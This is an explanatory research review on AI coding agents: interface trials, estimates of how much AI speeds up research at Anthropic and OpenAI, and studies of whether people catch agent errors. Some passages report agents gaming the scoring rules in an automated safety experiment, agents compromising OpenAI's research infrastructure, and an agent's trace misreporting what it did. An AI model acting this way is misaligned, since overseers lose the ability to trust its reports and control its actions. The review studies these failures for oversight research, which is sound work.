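*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compares written instructions to an AI, direct manipulation of objects on the screen, and a combination of the two. Its researchers chose tasks that people could complete with every tool but that no tool could fully automate, and tried to draw conclusions that would still hold after the next model release. They expect stronger models to introduce fewer faults, but doubt that this will help programmers judge how far an agent's changes reach or whether those changes are desirable.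 In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people using a coding agent did worse than people using a chatbot on most questions about the code they had produced.

A trial that isolated the effect of the interface would give every developer the same model version, permissions, and amount of computing power. Developers would list their tasks in advance, as in METR's trials, and researchers would randomly assign one of two interfaces to each task. One interface might show an agent's finished changes as a plain list of edited lines. The other might let the developer edit the agent's plan first, then group the changes by purpose. Everyone would practice with both interfaces beforehand. The model's output would still differ between the two groups of tasks because developers would give it different instructions, but that difference would be part of the interface's effect.

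The researchers could then repeat the trial with a stronger model, because an interface may help more with one model than with another. Suppose a team completes the following number of tasks a week:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic interface | 10 | 14 |
| Better interface | 12 | 20 |

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company doubles its output from 10 to 20 by upgrading both its AI model and its interface. The interface adds 43 percent to output if the company upgrades the model first, but only 20 percent if it upgrades the interface first. The interface's share of the gain therefore depends on the model people use with it, so a trial with last year's model could greatly underestimate how much the same interface speeds up work today.

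This design would also avoid much of the trouble METR had. Both groups would have AI, so developers would have little reason to refuse or to withhold their best tasks. But the difference between two interfaces is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so the trial would have to be large. The interval for METR's new recruits was 24 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take about four times as much data.

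Besides measuring time, the researchers could plant faults in copies of the projects, where no real users would be affected, and count how many of the faults people caught. Time alone would not be enough, because an interface could save time just by leading people to check less.

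## How much do the tools speed up AI research, and does safety research gain as much?

Most programmers in the trials were building ordinary software, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether AI tools speed up the development of stronger models. AI companies have more direct evidence, because their staff use today's models to build the next ones. But this evidence comes from internal records and surveys, not randomized trials, and the companies decide how much of it to publish.

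### Code, self-estimates and judgment

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

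According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic does not claim that its research sped up by nearly that much, so the number of lines is becoming a worse measure of research speed as agents write more of them.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams to estimate how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about 4x. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude what METR calls Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and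 coarse questions.

Anthropic tested research judgment separately, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Claude models received only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

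The test doesn't establish that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the company picked moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. A model that won 64 percent of the time against weak choices and 20 percent against strong ones would win 42 percent of an equal mixture. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. However, the judge was also a Claude model and may favor the kind of step that newer Claude models propose.

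Claude does much better when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training is unlikely to speed up as much. The comparison with a person is still fair because both start from the same code.

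### The interface, the model or the permission to act

Anthropic's code output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It turned upward in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste, and again in 2026, when the models began to work alone for longer.

The first turn seems to come from the interface and from permission to run code. When a chat model suggests faulty code, a person has to run it and report the error, while an agent that can run the code gets the error message at once and tries again. That would save the engineer many small steps even with the same model, but the models also improved. In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half.

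The second turn looks more like an effect of the model. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Most of the growth therefore came after engineers had used Claude Code for most of a year, and it coincided with them getting access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also introduced auto mode in March 2026, which let Claude Code act with far fewer approvals.

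The effects of the three causes probably multiply. A weak model allowed to work all night would mostly produce errors, and a strong model in a chat window would sit idle most of the night unless someone was there to paste its code. Anthropic's published figures support the claim that the three causes together raised output, but they include no comparison that would separate them, so they don't show whether a better display contributed.

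One of Anthropic's measures is also ambiguous about oversight. The company reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and offers this as evidence that Claude's code works. But corrections would also become rarer if people stopped looking for mistakes. The same ambiguity affects Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decides which sessions count as successes, partly by whether the person had to correct the agent.

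### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked in July 2026 what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. Kwa started from a standard economic formula:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and planning experiments. METR's example of the engineer who divides the day between documents and pull requests uses the same formula with β = ½. If researchers produce M times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by

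research uplift = M^β

If M = 8 and researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is √8, or 2.83x. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9x if the share were 30 percent and 4.3x if it were 70 percent.

The formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, at 1. Kwa therefore tried a more general version that allows other values:

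U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

U is the research uplift and g is how many times more code a person produces per hour. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but for each value of σ only one value of g fits an eightfold rise in code.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
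| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift is almost the same whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to the other work, so only a very large coding speedup could explain eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the increase.

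Kwa points out that this stability is a mathematical coincidence that holds only when M is close to e², or about 7.4. With the newer code figure, M = 45, the same equations give 3.7x at the lowest elasticity in the table, 6.7x at the middle one and 12x at the highest. A research uplift calculated from M = 45 would therefore be close to a guess.

Even the calculation for M = 8 treats all code alike. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, and got between 2.3x and 2.7x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

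### Why the uplift may be smaller

Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the true uplift could be below 2x. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the middle of that range, then eight times as many lines amount to only 4.4 times as much code, and the uplift falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that this explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level.

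Researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. The formula allows for code losing some value as it becomes plentiful, but perhaps not enough.

The third reason is that researchers may not divide their time sensibly. The formula assumes that they code only as long as coding is the best use of the next hour. If they code more because directing agents is fun, their extra output is weaker evidence of its value. Kwa expects this problem to grow as the tools improve.

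Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's first trial, found a 2x uplift plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6x.

The uplift could also be larger, because all of these calculations assume that AI doesn't help with the half of the job that is not coding. If it made that half 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x. The staff's median estimate of 4x suggests some help of this kind, though it has the usual problems of self-reports.

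### From researchers to progress

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses weights proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

research progress = labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by 2.83 and computing power does not change, progress increases by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. To double progress, AI would have to multiply labor by about 3.5.

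Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes clear that Greenblatt's formula covers only progress in software, meaning better training methods and model designs. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster researchers do not directly add. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. This implies that software accounted for half to two-thirds of earlier progress. If so, Kwa's 1.77x would make models improve only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

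These conversions matter because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling of progress as a warning sign. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. Greenblatt thinks about 5x would be enough. A company that overestimates the uplift required could pass its own threshold while its staff surveys still looked reassuring.

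### How fast Anthropic's models have improved

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly during 2026. In April the company described the speedup as well short of twofold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for automated research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the public version described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, and acknowledged that the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

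METR read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. The share had been under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

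The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

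That estimate depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, where AI progress is easiest to measure and perhaps fastest. The largest problem is that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

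The result still surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of its assessment. If the pace rose from 1x to 1.9x, AI would have supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, enough on its own to raise the pace to about 1.7x. METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation.

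Tadepalli objects that METR left out a different use of computing power, the experiments researchers run before training a full model. When researchers work faster, their company has a strong reason to buy more of this computing power, since their ideas would otherwise wait to be tested. Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in computing power for experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under METR's central estimate, AI alone would then have raised the pace to less than 1.45x.

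The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But Tadepalli concludes that the distinction between faster researchers and more computing power strengthens the case for regulations that limit computing power for research, because a limit would slow progress even at a company with very good tools.

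Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works in the other direction, estimating the labor uplift from the doubled pace of progress. If software progress has sped up two to three times, and labor and computing power matter equally, the labor uplift must be the square of that, or roughly 4x to 9x. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labor. Cotra estimates about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

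The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-reports have exaggerated speedups before and Cotra's 10x assumes that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, a much smaller labor uplift would explain the same progress. On current evidence, AI tools have probably sped up model development at Anthropic meaningfully, perhaps by half or more, but are unlikely to have sped it up nearly as much as they have increased the volume of code.

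### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

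These figures measure effort rather than results, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the figures do. Its data on steering are more useful for judging interfaces. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

If that is typical, the speed of AI research still depends on how easily a researcher can notice that an agent has gone wrong and correct it. An interface that makes this easier would make agents more steerable and increase the number of tasks they complete successfully.

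### An automated safety experiment

Safety research also has an example of large gains. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the weak model's own score on a task. The ceiling was the score that the strong model reached when it trained on correct answers. Researchers then tried to get the strong model as close as possible to the ceiling using only the weak model's supervision:

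share of the gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the real gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic says people made no meaningful contribution except to set the direction.

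The comparison gives the agents an advantage in working time, since they worked 800 hours in total, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80. But the agents used only about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour, which a safety team could easily afford. An organization that cared about results per dollar would have good reason to use agents on similar problems.

A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents found ways to score well under those rules. A method that supervises one small model almost perfectly may exploit some feature of the test that larger models lack. The agents raised their scores quickly, but it is much less certain that they made progress on the problem the scores were meant to represent.

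Capabilities researchers face this problem too, since a trick that helps a small model may fail in a large one. But they normally find out when they train the large model and it does no better. Safety researchers want methods for models whose answers nobody can check, so a failure in use may go unnoticed. To catch it beforehand, they would need a better test, and designing tests is the part of the work that people still did in this experiment.

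### Whether safety research gains as much

There is little direct evidence on whether safety researchers speed up as much as capabilities researchers. Anthropic reported a single median for all its research teams. In METR's survey, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR's own staff gave low answers, but this is weak evidence that safety research gains less, because the answers probably reflect caution about self-reports.

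Kwa's formula can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose capabilities researchers used to spend 50 percent of their time coding and safety researchers 30 percent, because safety research involves more argument and test design. Suppose also that safety research depends much less on computing power.

| | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent coding before AI | 50% | 30% |
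| Labor uplift from 8x code | 2.83x | 1.87x |
| Weight of labor | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Speedup of research | 1.77x | 1.75x |

With these illustrative numbers, safety researchers gain much less from the tools, but a shortage of computing power holds them back less, so the two fields speed up almost equally. A safety team that trains large models to test its methods would depend less on labor and more on computing power, so it could fall behind.

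Growth in computing power, which Kwa puts at about threefold a year, is a separate advantage for capabilities research. With the weights in the table, even if computing power tripled for both fields, the pace of capabilities research would be multiplied by 1.64 and that of safety research by only 1.12.

The formula also leaves out the time spent checking results. Suppose a capabilities project takes 36 hours of work and 4 hours of checking, because a test score settles most questions. Suppose a safety project takes 24 hours of work and 16 hours of checking, because the researcher has to work out whether a good score means what it appears to mean. If agents make the work ten times faster but don't speed up the checking, the capabilities project drops from 40 hours to 7.6, a 5.3x speedup. The safety project drops from 40 hours to 18.4, a 2.2x speedup.

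If a better interface halves the checking time in both fields, the capabilities project takes 5.6 hours and the safety project 10.4. Compared with agents alone, the interface speeds up capabilities research by 36 percent and safety research by 77 percent. Safety research therefore regains some of the relative speed it lost when agents took over the easily checked work. This is a reason to expect tools for checking work to be more protective than tools for producing it, even when everyone can use them.

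In the example, an interface halves the time spent checking safety research, which may be too generous. A good display can help a researcher read and compare an agent's experiments and spot a result that depends on one odd case, but the researcher still has to judge whether success on a small model is evidence about a much more capable one. If most of the 16 hours goes into that judgment, the interface will save little time.

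### Aiming the gains at safety work

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, and gives this as one of its reasons for building one. The argument is strongest for safety problems with a clear score, such as finding planted faults or security holes, because people can leave the work to agents and check the results afterward. On those problems, cheap AI labor could let a small safety field do work it could never have hired enough people to do.

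Even if AI tools can do safety work, a company may choose to do little of it. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It would therefore need to give safety more than a proportional share of the new AI labor, especially if an hour of that labor produces less trustworthy progress on safety than on capabilities.

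A company can redirect its resources when it wants to, as OpenAI's own data show. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. For about two weeks, most of the computing power it used for this training on Astra, its most advanced class of model, went to testing safety and security improvements.

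The data also show how easily researchers can shift computing power between models. In August, OpenAI put new restrictions on Astra, and the computing power researchers gave it in this kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Their use of other models rose at the same time, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI concludes that restricted computing power will naturally flow to other uses. Safety research would receive some of it only if the company decided to direct it there.

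Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has done so. According to Bot Mutiny, METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion. The September post had named this split as one of three things the public ought to know.

Such a check would first need a definition of capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose one for laws or voluntary agreements that would slow capabilities research by limiting the computing power companies spend on it. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower rule so that companies can put their remaining computing power into safety, but they think missing real capabilities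 work is much worse than including some harmless work by mistake. If the narrower rule proved too hard to enforce, they would consider dropping its exemption for safety.

Without this kind of limit on computing power, a tool that saves every researcher time also speeds up work on the next model. Under a binding limit, capabilities researchers would soon run out of computing power to test the ideas the tool helped them produce, while safety researchers who mainly read, argue and inspect could use all the time it saved. But Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing power as negligible, so their rule would not restrict the interfaces themselves. Capabilities researchers could still use better interfaces to choose their experiments more carefully and make more progress with the same amount of computing power.

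## Do interfaces built for oversight help people catch errors?

Researchers test whether an interface helps people notice AI errors by giving them AI output with known errors, varying what they see alongside it, and counting how many errors they catch. Some designs have helped on short tasks, but several plausible ones mainly changed how quickly people decided or how sure they felt. Many missed errors come from overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output without checking it well enough.

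### Experiments with older AI systems

In the early experiments, AI systems advised people on one decision at a time, and most were much weaker than current models. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. In previous studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

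On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer did not help further, with 88 percent right. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the answer was wrong, because they became more willing to accept it.

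The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful answers less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they take an AI's advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals. Some saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

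When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the designs that made them think. On those meals, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people using the designs that made them think and 8 percent for people who saw the advice immediately. Making people think therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

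Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same, at 57 and 56 percent, so people may also have made slightly worse use of good advice. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore pick one that helps users catch fewer errors.

### Combining the experiments

To combine experiments that measure different things, researchers convert each result into an effect size. A common one is Hedges' g:

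g = (average with A − average with B) / standard deviation

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. If g is 0.5, the averages differ by half a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

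The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review may add less accuracy as models improve, even if it remains useful for checking whether an AI is pursuing the right goal.

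The same researchers later had AI agents repeat the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, studies that showed explanations found larger gains over people alone. This does not show that explanations helped people catch errors, because the studies also differed in other ways, and explanations could produce such gains just by making people follow an AI that was usually right.

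### Checking an agent's trace

An agent's work is harder to check than a single piece of advice, because an error may be in any of dozens of steps. Most agents provide a trace, a record of their plans, actions and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user.

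In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the standard trace, which combines step descriptions, summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, as people often do with slow agents. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

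Participants did better on the other two tasks, failing one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza and five of ten at collecting recipes. They found the trace long and repetitive, and many focused on the final answer. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers then designed three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, in order, with arrows between them.
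- **Citations:** a written summary in which each underlined phrase opens the screenshot that supports it.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to check two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
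|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took about a third longer. Each display also had different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to check.

Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order, but it may not show that the agent misread one of them. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, which drew their attention to choices the agent could have made differently.

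### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants checked four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

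The counts in this table follow from the study's published averages.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

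Participants caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but they caught no more errors than with the standard trace. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the effect size for time is roughly −41 / 62, or −0.65 after the correction for small samples (negative because the time fell). Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, an effect size of only 0.18, entirely because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the standard trace.

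When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the standard trace (effect size 0.85). With the standard trace, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. Sending only the uncertain cases to a second reviewer would therefore have helped catch missed errors with the standard trace, but not with the new interface.

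The green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had not met still got a check mark if the trace listed it as met. A trace helps only if it reflects what the agent did. In the first study, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two.

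This interface saved time but didn't improve people's ability to notice errors, so it doesn't meet the definition of oversight progress. The missed-errors calculation implies that more errors would get through if a team used the saved time for more work of the same quality. However, participants could also do the tasks themselves in a browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The interface might matter more in everyday use, where people are less willing to repeat the agent's work.

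### When the automatic checks pass

Programmers often rely on automatic tests to check whether an agent's code works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when those tests miss something. The experiment examines how people check an agent's work, but it does not compare interfaces, because everyone used the same one.

Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

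Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent) for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had left a defect in place as when they had fixed one.

Participants did more checking than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often checked the wrong thing, so lack of effort does not fully explain the misses. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but didn't. Some checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have been zero.

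Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognized what it meant in 30. An interface might therefore help most by showing which requirements the automatic checks do not cover, which Dissanayake and colleagues suggest but did not test.

The study also casts doubt on judging reviewers by their activity or by how often they use AI agents. Participants who fixed a defect did not type faster or move the cursor more than those who missed it. They spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so measuring activity could lead a company to reward the wrong behavior. Frequent users of AI agents were no better than others at fixing silent defects, although people with more Python experience were. The result for frequent users is weak evidence against the claim in *Cyborgism* that close work with models makes people better overseers,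 since people can use an agent often without studying how it behaves.

### Why alertness may fade

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and one more fix would have doubled it to 18 percent. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about as many silent defects before seeing a visible failure as after it.

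If the effect is real, it makes reliable agents harder to oversee. People will see longer stretches of correct work between a better agent's failures, so their alertness will have more time to fade.

Telling people about the errors they missed may have a longer effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their success with silent defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, and their confidence hardly changed, but they were better at recognizing defects. Practice could also explain the improvement, since there was no comparison group without this feedback.

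### A map of the software

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface meant to help programmers understand a project while an agent changes it. It adds a map of the project's main functions next to the chat window and marks the parts the agent is working on. In a trial with 16 developers, half had the map and half had only the chat.

The two groups scored about the same on a test of how well they understood the features they had built, with medians of 6.0 and 5.5 points out of 16. Developers with the map earned more of their points by explaining how parts of the software fit together, while the others earned more by saying where particular code was. Those with the map also kept a steadier pace over three tasks and trusted the agent slightly less.

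The trial cannot show whether the map helps people catch errors, because every task passed its tests. All eight developers with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Their lower trust would be useful if it made them more suspicious of bad changes than of good ones, but the trial did not measure whether it did.

### Interfaces that did raise accuracy

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest improvement. In the study, 125 university students checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, and nine of the ten contained a planted error.

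| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The figures for identifying the wrong step are the better evidence. A student could have scored 90 percent on the first measure, higher than the average for any format, by marking every solution as wrong, but could have done well on the second only by finding the wrong steps. The experiment shows little about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution. Students were slightly faster with the new formats, but those differences could have been due to chance.

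*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found a larger improvement with records of real coding sessions. People answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95 percent right in an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace, a visual display of the agent's work, compared with 76 percent in about 100 seconds with the standard log of OpenCode, a coding agent. But people knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a programmer at work first has to suspect that something is wrong.

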